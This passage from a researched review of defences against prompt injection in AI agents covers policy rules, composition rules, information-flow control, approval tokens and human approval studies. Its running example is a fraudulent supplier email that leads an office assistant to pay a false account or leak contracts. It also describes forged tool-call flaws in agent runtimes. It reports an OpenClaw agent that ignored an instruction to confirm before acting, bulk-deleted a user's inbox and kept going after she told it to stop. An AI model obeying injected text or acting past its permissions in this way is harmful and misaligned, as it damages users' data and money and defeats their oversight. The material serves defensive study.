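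On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell to 3.9%, from 70.3% without a defence. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Both the agent and the policy writer used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

The researchers approved every expansion automatically in the main tests, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show how good the generated rules were, but give little evidence of the value of confinement. Without any updates, the initial rules reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them would take little work on these tasks, but the reviewer would need to read them carefully.

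*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand, and that malicious tool results may lead an update to relax the rules. Shi and colleagues tested three attacks aimed at the updates, again with automatic approval, and found that attack success rose only marginally. The result is encouraging, but the test was lighter than the long adaptive searches that broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues examined.

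### When the request names no account

Progent bases its first rules on the user's request. The employee's request to pay this week's invoices contains no account numbers, so a rule based on it must either leave the payee unrestricted or depend on information that the agent reads later.

This weakness appeared when *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, or 16 successes in 288 tests. Twelve of the 16 came from two requests to pay a bill, one "like last month", and the other four came from refund requests. None of these requests named the recipient's account, so the generated rules allowed the attacker's account.

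Yu and colleagues' own system, NOMOS, takes its rules from an organisation's written policy. For the banking tasks, the rule allowed payments only to parties that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. No payment reached the attacker's account, although in 8 of the 288 tests the agent sent an injected payment to a known payee. The rule also blocked payment of one legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

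Without an attack, agents completed 79.2% of tasks with no defence, 70.8% with NOMOS and 62.5% with Progent. The test had only 16 tasks, so the difference between NOMOS and Progent could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues work for the company that developed NOMOS, and they could reproduce only the automatic version of Progent.

Transaction history would be a risky source of account details for supplier payments, because a single successful payment to a fraudster adds the fraudster's account to the history. A register that only authorised staff can edit doesn't have this problem.

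Turning a written policy into rules can also introduce errors. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked the two lookup tools needed to authenticate anyone. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google researchers, describes a system whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done and read. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount in that list. The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions. Data that the agent reads later can supply a value for a check but cannot change the check itself.

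Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and tested whether each policy would allow any sequence of tool calls that achieved the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them. These results are not comparable with Progent's 1.0%, which is the share of attacks that succeeded against a particular model.

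Even a rule of this kind fails if it takes the account number from the supplier's latest email instead of the register.

Some attacks need no forbidden tool call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one in which a travel agent recommends the attacker's business in its final answer, without using a tool. Rules on individual calls can also miss a harmful combination of permitted calls.

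### Where the check sits

A rule works poorly in the model's instructions, although that is the simplest place to put it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models that could see tools they had no permission to use. The models made unauthorised calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others, up to 37% of adversarial attempts still succeeded.

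The researchers then put a separate program, called a proxy, between the agent and its MCP tools. The proxy hid the tools the agent had no permission to use and checked each call, which reduced unauthorised calls to zero. That result follows from the design, as long as the proxy has correct information. The proxy would not stop an attacker who could forge tokens or tamper with the list of tools.

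A check outside the model can still miss a tool call if it runs only when the model does. In August 2026, the security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of flaws they call CoreBreak. Agent runtimes are the software that executes tool calls, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that runtimes from AWS, Google and Vercel accepted data shaped like a tool call without proof that the model had issued it. In several cases the model never ran, so its instructions and content filters could not stop the call.

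The flaws differed in what an attacker needed. At AWS, the attacker had to be an authenticated user of the service. At Google, the attacker had to be able to add events to the agent's session or submit messages that contained tool calls. At Vercel, malicious code already had to be running inside the agent's sandbox, a restricted area meant to isolate it.

All three companies released fixes. AWS's managed service now rejects tool calls that a caller supplies, and Google's software compares an approval with the tool and arguments recorded in the session. Vercel's software accepts a call only with a one-time authorisation tied to something the model produced. AWS's open-source agent software still had a similar path in early August, and AWS documented the risk instead of removing it. Developers who use that software have to keep untrusted users from altering the message history. The companies'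 advisories don't cover whether anyone had used the flaws against a real deployment.

The agent's permissions still limit the damage from such a flaw, so a payment system that accepts only registered accounts would also reject a forged call to pay any other account. Rules built into the harness apply only to calls that pass through them. For example, Progent's proxy mode doesn't cover tools that are built into the agent and bypass MCP. Its library mode, which developers add to the agent's code, can cover these tools.

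Proof that the model issued a call would not have stopped the supplier fraud, because the model did issue the payment, based on the fraudulent email.

### Permissions that outlive their use

A company may stop using its office assistant after a trial and forget to revoke its access to the mailbox and the payment system. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports figures from Arrakis Security, a vendor that examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. The configurations of 19% of agents contained keys and tokens that never expire.

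People outside the company could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts a program without checking who sent the request. If the forgotten office assistant had one, an outsider could restart it with its old permissions. The assistant might then read the supplier's email when no employee was expecting it to pay anything.

These are a security vendor's figures about its own customers, so they may not hold for other companies. An agent that runs once a quarter would also count as dormant part of the time. But it is plausible, as Arrakis's chief executive says, that unused agents keep their access because in most companies nobody is responsible for them.

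Tokens that expire unless someone renews them would limit this risk even when a company forgets an agent. However, an agent that runs rarely, such as one that writes a quarterly report, could fail because its token had expired. A company might avoid that by giving long-lived tokens to agents that can only read a calendar, but leaving permission to make payments open between runs is much worse than having a run fail and requesting access again.

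## Permitted tools that are dangerous in combination

Rules that apply to single tool calls miss some harms that result from combining calls. The office assistant may need to read confidential supplier contracts to check invoices against them, and to send email to answer suppliers' questions. Neither permission alone is enough to leak a contract, but an injected instruction can make the assistant read one and email it to a competitor. A control that checks each call separately would allow both calls, because each is permitted.

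### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three, but removing any one of them prevents the theft.

The outward channel is hard to remove because so many tools can provide one. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as an outward channel, even if it only loads an image or shows the user a link, because the web address can contain stolen text. A mailbox supplies two ingredients at once, since it holds private messages and anyone can write to it.

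Vendors stopped most of the data thefts that Willison lists by blocking the way data left their own products. They can't block every such route for a customer who connects tools from several sources through MCP. Each tool may be reasonable by itself, but nobody has checked whether they are safe together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
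- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these three in one session. If it needs all three, a person has to supervise it, or the developer needs another reliable check.

The main difference from the trifecta is that property C covers changing things as well as sending data out. The table applies both ideas to harms an injected message could cause.

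| Harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| The office assistant emails a contract to a competitor | Covers it | Covers it |
| The assistant deletes supplier files | Doesn't cover it, because no data leaves | Covers it, because the assistant has all three properties |
| The assistant pays a false account | Doesn't cover it, because the fraudster wants money, not data | Covers it, for the same reason |
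| An agent with no private access deletes genuine posts from a public forum | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it, because the agent has only A and C |

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged that the trifecta deals only with data theft and praised Meta for covering changes of state as well. In a later addition, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A (processing untrusted input) and C (changing state or communicating externally) as safe, although it can do harm without any private data. He noted that making an exception for that pair would spoil the simplicity of Meta's rule.

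The Rule of Two correctly classes the false payment as a danger, but it doesn't specify a remedy. The company could remove A, the exposure to untrusted input, by letting the assistant read email only from known senders, but this would fail if the fraudster had broken into the supplier's real mailbox. Removing B would mean disconnecting the payment system. The remaining option is to restrict C, the ability to change things or communicate externally. Meta suggests letting an email agent write only to trusted recipients, or send a message only after a person has checked it. For payments, the equivalent of a trusted recipient is an account in the supplier register.

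Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But the web pages remain in its context, so an injection in them could still make it delete internal files. The switch therefore has to remove the agent's ability to change data as well as send it.

### Rules about combinations of actions

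The trifecta and the Rule of Two classify an agent by what it can do, whereas a composition rule depends on what the agent has already done. An agent under a composition rule can therefore keep two abilities that are dangerous together until it tries to combine them.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a system of such rules called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC). Every tool call goes through a gateway outside the model. A table assigns each tool to an action type, such as "read" or "send externally", and the gateway records the types used so far in the session.

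Let *H* be the set of action types already used, and let *X* be a list of forbidden pairs. The gateway refuses a new action of type *t* if

{*t*, *h*} ∈ *X* for any *h* in *H*.

If *X* contains the pair "read confidential file" and "send externally", the assistant can do either in a session but not both, regardless of order.

An attacker may be able to avoid the forbidden pairs by using more steps. In one of Muruaga's examples, the agent reads a confidential document, writes its contents somewhere else and then sends them through an internal channel. Forbidding any two of these steps could prevent a lot of ordinary work, so APC also has rules against ordered sequences of three or more actions. The gateway blocks the action that would complete a forbidden sequence, even if the agent has taken other actions in between.

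Muruaga proves that the pair rules work if every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one particular pair of action types, and *X* contains such a pair for each outcome. No series of permitted actions can then produce any of those outcomes.

The proof is by contradiction. If a permitted series produced a forbidden outcome, it would have to include both halves of a pair in *X*. But the gateway would have refused the later half, because the earlier one was already in the record when the agent attempted it.

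The argument is sound, but its conditions are demanding:

- The list *X* has to be complete, which depends on someone having thought of every harmful outcome.
- The gateway has to process one action at a time. Otherwise two sub-agents could each pass the check before the gateway had recorded either action.
- The list must stay fixed during the session.

Exceptions weaken the guarantee further. At the start of a session, the user's declared task can authorise both halves of a forbidden pair, and APC then removes that pair from the list. If *O* is the set of removed pairs, the proof applies only to

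*X*(effective) = *X* \ *O*,

which means the pairs in *X* that are not in *O*. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to email a supplier a summary of its contract. The task needs the pair "read" and "send", so APC removes it, and the pair rule no longer prevents the assistant from emailing the contract to someone else in the same session. Declared tasks cannot remove the rules on longer sequences.

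APC's other checks include approval for high-impact actions, narrower permissions at each delegation, and "intent binding", which blocks actions that don't fit the declared task. Some of the results below depend on these checks as well as on the composition rules.

### Three benchmarks and Muruaga's results

Researchers test defences like this on public collections of simulated attacks. Muruaga used three of them:

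- **InjecAgent** has 1,054 cases, in which an agent has one of 17 ordinary tools and an attacker tries to make it use one of 62 others. In 544 cases the aim is to steal data, and in 510 it is to do direct harm.
- **Agent Security Bench (ASB)** has 400 attack tools and 20 ordinary ones, spread over ten scenarios.
- **AgentDojo** simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests.

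AgentDojo hides attacks in places where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code, rather than another language model, then checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the money moved or the email went out. AgentDojo also measures whether the agent completed the user's task, so it can show how much a defence reduces the agent's ability to do its work.

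Muruaga tested his own system, whose rules he also wrote. For InjecAgent and ASB, instead of running a live model, he assumed that the agent had already obeyed the attacker and checked whether the gateway would block the call. This is why attacks succeed 100% of the time without a defence.

| Attack | No defence | Complete rules | Incomplete rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
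| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| ASB, "stealthy" attacks | 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| ASB, "disruptive" attacks | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The incomplete rules for InjecAgent left out just one pair of tools, which let through about 217 of the 544 thefts. A company that forgets one combination could therefore lose much of the protection without noticing.

Direct harm stayed at 60.4% because the remaining attacks need only one action, which the agent had permission to take, so there is no combination for a composition rule to block. The fraudulent supplier payment is one such attack. Forbidding payments after the assistant has read outside email would stop it from paying any invoices from the inbox, but allowing them also allows a payment to the fraudster, because APC doesn't check whether the account number in a call is the right one.

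The 30% on ASB had a different cause. Two tools had the action type "write" even though they send data out of the system. An existing rule would have blocked them if they had been given the correct type. The scheme's safety therefore depends on a table that someone has to fill in correctly for every tool.

For AgentDojo, Muruaga ran agents with live models but inserted the attacker's tool call himself, right after the agent's first legitimate call. This tests the gateway as if the attacker had fully taken over the model. Across 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, the success rate of data theft fell to 0%, from between 75% and 100% depending on the category. The rate for destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and the rate for attacks that manipulated records fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Intent binding produced most of the last two reductions.

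Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action had the same type as one the task required, such as adding a calendar event. In the other four, the agent deleted a file because the rules lacked the pair "read" and "delete". Muruaga's own measure had put the coverage of those office rules at 100%. The measure counts only the harmful outcomes listed by whoever wrote the rules, so it can't reveal any they forgot.

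The next table shows the share of user tasks that agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in 949 pairs of tasks and attacks. In the strict setting, the gateway refused every action that needed approval. In the interactive setting, a simulated person approved those actions.

| Domain | No defence | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
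| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Change overall, in percentage points | | −13.9 | −8.6 |

Most of the cost came from refused work, not delay, since the checks usually took well under a millisecond.

Muruaga also tested an earlier version of Progent, which applies rules to the arguments of single calls. With handwritten rules, Progent also stopped every attack in the domains he could test. Its agents completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, about the same as APC's in the interactive setting. These tests don't show that composition rules are better than good rules on single calls. The two could work together, since Progent can check an account number and APC can connect an email with an earlier read.

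An attacker who knows the rules might succeed more often than the attacks counted in these figures. Muruaga tested APC against 24 variants designed to get past it, and APC blocked 23. The one that succeeded split a leak across two sessions. Muruaga designed all of these attacks himself, and no outside team has reported trying to get past APC.

### Controlling where data goes

Composition rules can block harmless actions because they track what the assistant has done and ignore the content involved. A rule that stops the assistant from emailing outsiders after it has read a confidential contract also blocks an email that only confirms a meeting. Information-flow control tracks the data instead. As in MemLineage, the memory system described earlier, anything derived from a piece of data inherits its labels, and software checks those labels before a tool call.

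*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes the usual labels. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records who may have written or influenced it.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the labels combine as sets:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

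Suppose the accounts and legal teams are allowed to read a contract, and the accounts and sales teams are allowed to read a price list. Only the accounts team is then allowed to read a summary of both. If an outsider wrote either of two documents, the outsider may have influenced anything based on both.

Two policies follow from these labels. The agent may send data only to people on that data's list of readers, and it may take a consequential action only if no untrusted writer influenced the decision.

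This is hard to apply to language models because everything in the context can affect everything the model writes. A careful system therefore has to give each output the labels of the whole context. After the assistant has read one outside email, every later decision counts as untrusted and the system blocks the payment. When Costa and colleagues added these checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent and tested it on AgentDojo, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

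One solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

### CaMeL and the supplier's email

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) implements the dual pattern as a working system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it operates. CaMeL would handle the request to pay this week's supplier invoices as follows.

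**Planning.** The privileged model sees only the employee's request and descriptions of the tools. Before anything opens the mailbox, it writes a short program, which might look like this:

```
emails = search_mailbox("invoice")
for email in emails:
    bill = quarantined_model("Find the supplier, amount, due date and account", email)
    if due_this_week(bill.due_date):
        pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
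```

As CaMeL runs the program, the quarantined model reads each email and returns the requested values. If the fraudster's email contains a command such as "forward the contracts to this address", the command does not affect the plan, because no line of the program forwards anything. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs, but cannot add a new one.

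**Labelling.** CaMeL records where each value came from. The value `bill.account` gets a label showing that it came from an outside email.

Before the `pay` call runs, CaMeL checks the labels on the call's arguments against a policy. If the policy accepts account numbers only from the supplier register, CaMeL refuses any payment whose account number came from another source.

The last step is needed to stop this fraud. The plan already takes an account number from an email and sends money to that account, so the false email doesn't need to change the plan. Without a policy on the account, CaMeL would follow the program correctly and pay the fraudster.

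A better program would use the quarantined model only to extract the supplier's name, then look up the account in the register. Even then, the outside email determines which entry the program looks up, so strict labelling would still mark the result as influenced by an outsider. The policy would have to allow that influence, but the worst remaining error would be a wrong amount or a payment to the wrong registered supplier.

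Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, with no policies, on a version of AgentDojo in which agents delegate to one another. Attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, so protecting the plan stopped nearly all of these attacks. But we can infer little from this result about the false bank details, which don't depend on changing the plan.

They describe CaMeL's loss of usefulness in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest, and expect it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL's programs are also a weak point. The programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where information will go. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

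### FIDES and the cost of its checks

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which applies the same labels but lets the planning model choose one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, instead of requiring a complete program at the start. When a tool returns data less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores it under a name such as `email_1` and shows the model only the name. The model can pass `email_1` to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it, without seeing the text.

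If the planning model can use untrusted data while its context stays trusted, a policy can apply different rules to each argument of a call. For a message, it might require a trusted recipient but allow the text to come from a web search. For a payment, it should require a trusted account number.

The planning model can also read a stored value. Its context then takes on that value's label, and later actions may be blocked. To reduce this blocking, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. A policy may accept such a short answer even from an untrusted email, because it has too little room for an injected command.

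On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues reached these counts after reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand and removing some that were wrong. They had also labelled as untrusted every data field that any AgentDojo attack used. A company using FIDES would have to work out which fields an attacker could use, and could miss one.

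The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack. The last row gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
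| Tasks whose steps depend on data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES had a task completion rate about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent with checks. But its rate was about 34 points lower than that of the ordinary agent without checks, on a simple average of the four domains. A company deciding whether to add these controls would care more about the second comparison.

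Part of the loss came from the model's mistakes, such as confusing the names of stored values. A stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so current ones may lose less. But better models still cannot complete the tasks that the policies block on purpose.

FIDES also allows one kind of leak because, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out, it doesn't track secrets through decisions that depend on them. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier only when the contract contains a penalty clause. The email might include nothing confidential, but its arrival reveals that the clause exists. Costa and colleagues accept this leak deliberately, because preventing it would mean blocking almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret.

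How much usefulness a company loses to information-flow controls may also depend on how it arranges its agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used an abstract model to vary the number of agents, their connections and each agent's tools. Some features of the arrangement closely tracked the loss, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. More densely connected systems lost less. Results for a single agent may therefore not carry over, which is a reason to test these controls on the actual arrangement.

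### Six simpler patterns

CaMeL and FIDES need special software to run the plan and track labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, some of which are much easier to build. All but the last limit what outside text can do after the agent has read it. The table applies them to the invoices.

| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What the false email could still do |
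|---|---|---|
| Action selector | It turns the request into a prewritten command, such as "pay approved invoices", and never reads the result | Nothing through the model |
| Plan, then execute | It fixes the list of tool calls before reading any email | Change the account or amount in a planned payment |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice | Have itself counted as an invoice |
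| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the emails, and the planning model handles the results by name | Change the values in those results |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | It removes the user's request from the context once it has turned it into a query | Whatever it could do before, because this pattern guards against malicious text in the request itself |

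Only the action selector keeps the false number out completely, because the accounting system supplies the payee, but it can do only what someone has written a command for. In the patterns that fix the plan in advance, the email can still supply a false value, so they need a check on the account, as CaMeL does.

Map-reduce is useful where a short answer is enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects invoice files and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, instructions in a malicious file can make it collect other documents and send them elsewhere. If a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no, the malicious file can only get itself included.

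Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply the patterns to an email and calendar assistant. They don't measure the loss of usefulness, but they expect it to be small when the plan is fixed in advance, because the choice and order of such an assistant's actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. Measurements by Costa and colleagues partly support this. Only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks depended on data in that way, but about 44% of its banking tasks did.

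### When the next step depends on the email

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to go through this week's supplier emails and handle each one. One supplier wants a copy of a purchase order, another disputes an amount, and the fraudster reports new bank details. The assistant has to read the emails to know what to do, and reading them exposes it to attack.

The Rule of Two calls for human supervision here because the assistant has all three properties. APC needs a declared task broad enough to cover every likely reply, which means removing some of the forbidden pairs. An action selector can't do the job because it never reads the emails.

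CaMeL can handle requests that its planning model foresaw. Its program could have the quarantined model sort each email into one of several kinds, with a branch for each, but an email that fits none of them would have to go to a person. FIDES can similarly restrict answers to a fixed list, and because it plans as it goes, it doesn't need every later step written in advance. Costa and colleagues left fixed-list answers out of their main tests, so their results don't show how well this works.

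Fully open-ended requests remain a problem. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of the resulting payments and account changes by design, because it cannot distinguish the instructions the user meant from any that an attacker added. It completed one task of this type that it should have blocked. The user had asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, and it judged by the amount alone, without reading the untrusted descriptions. Its answer was correct, but judging without the descriptions will not always give the right answer.

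Many defences share this limitation. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 34 could not support tasks in which the user's request refers the agent to instructions elsewhere. A defence can therefore do well on a benchmark made up mostly of fixed tasks and still be of little use to someone who wants an assistant to deal with their inbox. *SPA* (2026), one attempt to address this, plans every step before any tool runs and keeps labels on stored results between requests.

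Fixed lists of answers are the most practical compromise so far, but their safety depends on what the program does with each answer. A choice from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. That is too little for an injected command, but enough to report that a supplier has changed banks. If the program then updates the supplier's payment details, one false "yes" prompted by a fraudster's email could redirect every later payment. If it instead asks someone in accounts to phone the supplier on a number already on file, the email can trigger only a phone call.

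## Approval of single actions and isolation of the machine

Several of these designs ask a person to approve certain actions, such as the assistant paying a new account. Approval limits an attack's reach only if the agent can't skip the request and the person considers it before answering. Isolation, which restricts the machine the agent runs on, limits reach even when nobody is watching. Lecture slides from UT Austin treat isolation and approval as separate settings, where isolation determines what an agent can access and approval determines when it must ask.

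### Telling the model to ask, and making it ask

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting" on her inbox, but it began deleting her messages in bulk (Fortune, 2026). She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox. Yue believes that the larger one triggered compaction, which replaces the full context with a summary, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. If so, the summary may have left out her instruction.

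Yue's request was only text in the model's context, which a model can lose or disregard. When approval is enforced, the harness holds the tool call and runs it only after someone agrees. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code works this way, with the harness enforcing permission rules regardless of the written instructions.

Developers often write security rules that the harness has no built-in way to enforce. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found that only about 4–16% of the security rules had a matching built-in control. These controls can block a particular command, but they can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because they can't tell which text is secret. Some teams may have written their own checks, so the share of rules that nothing enforces could be smaller than these figures imply.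 But the instruction file doesn't show developers which rules the harness enforces.

### What an approval has to cover

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect an action. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must apply to exactly the action that then runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first condition if the agent, or anyone else who can write there, can supply it. An approval of a whole session fails the second, because the agent can use it for a payment other than the one intended.

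European payment rules already deal with the second problem. The code a customer enters to confirm an online payment must be tied to the amount and payee the customer sees, and changing either makes the code invalid.

Muruaga's system, APC, extends this to any tool call. An approval is a token containing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the type of action, its target and all its parameters. Before running the call, the gateway recalculates the hash and compares the two. If the employee approves $4,200 for one account and the agent changes a digit of the account number, the hashes differ and the gateway refuses. The token also expires, works only once and is valid only in the session that produced it. In Muruaga's tests, the gateway refused tokens that broke any of these three limits or were presented with different parameters.

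Kodathala and colleagues audited ten existing agent runtimes. In four of the eight they could measure for this, something could change an action after a person had approved it.

The person approving an action also has to see what the agent will actually do. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks for a report to go to the user's boss, and a compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address. If the agent writes the approval request, it can leave out the copy. The researchers tested this case on 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the request when the agent described it, and all 15 refused when trusted software produced the description from the tool call itself. Across the wider tests, the trusted description raised the share of attacks that these models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks,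 mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The researchers tested no people, so the figures don't show how often an employee would notice an attack.

Even an accurate description in the approval request may not stop the payment for the supplier's invoice from going to a fraudster. The request would show the right amount and the fraudster's account number, but an employee who doesn't know the supplier's number by heart would have no reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The payment system should therefore check the account number against the supplier register and report any mismatch in the request.

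### Scoring an action's impact

Asking about every action would make the assistant slow to use, so APC asks only when an action's impact score is above a threshold. The score for an action *a* is

*I*(*a*) = *w*ᵨ × irreversibility + *w*ᵦ × blast radius + *w*ₛ × data sensitivity

Each property has a value from 0 to 1, and the weights *w* determine how much each one counts. If *I*(*a*) exceeds the threshold *θ*, the gateway requires an approval token.

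The weights and values below are illustrative, not Muruaga's, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Action | Irreversibility (weight 0.4) | Blast radius (weight 0.4) | Data sensitivity (weight 0.2) | Score | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.16 | No |
| Pay an invoice | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.70 | Yes |
| Permanently delete one file | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.46 | No |

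The last row shows a weakness of adding the three values. The deletion can't be undone, but its low blast radius and sensitivity keep the score under the threshold. A company could add a rule that irreversible actions always need approval.

Muruaga suggests fitting the weights to experts' ranking of actions by risk, or estimating them from past incidents. He would set the threshold so that less than 1% of actions wrongly run without approval and fewer than 15% need approval. These targets can conflict, because if an assistant mostly pays invoices, no threshold can catch the risky actions and still require approval for fewer than 15% of all actions.

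The score uses a preset blast radius for each kind of action, so a payment to the fraudster may score the same as one to a real supplier. The score determines whether someone reviews the payment, and the reviewer still has to spot the fraud. If approval instead depends on the amount, a compromised agent can split a large payment into several small ones. APC limits this with a budget for the whole session. In one test, with a budget of two transfers, it blocked the third.

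### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate does not by itself show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object when asked to approve the work as a whole.

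In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was testing a product meant to replace these prompts. Still, the decline within a session fits the accounts of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when rushed. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want.

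Many people turn approval prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that asking people for approval less often, so that they take each question more seriously, may not be enough. In its experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance.

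| How permission worked | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model screened actions and the person decided the ones it flagged | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

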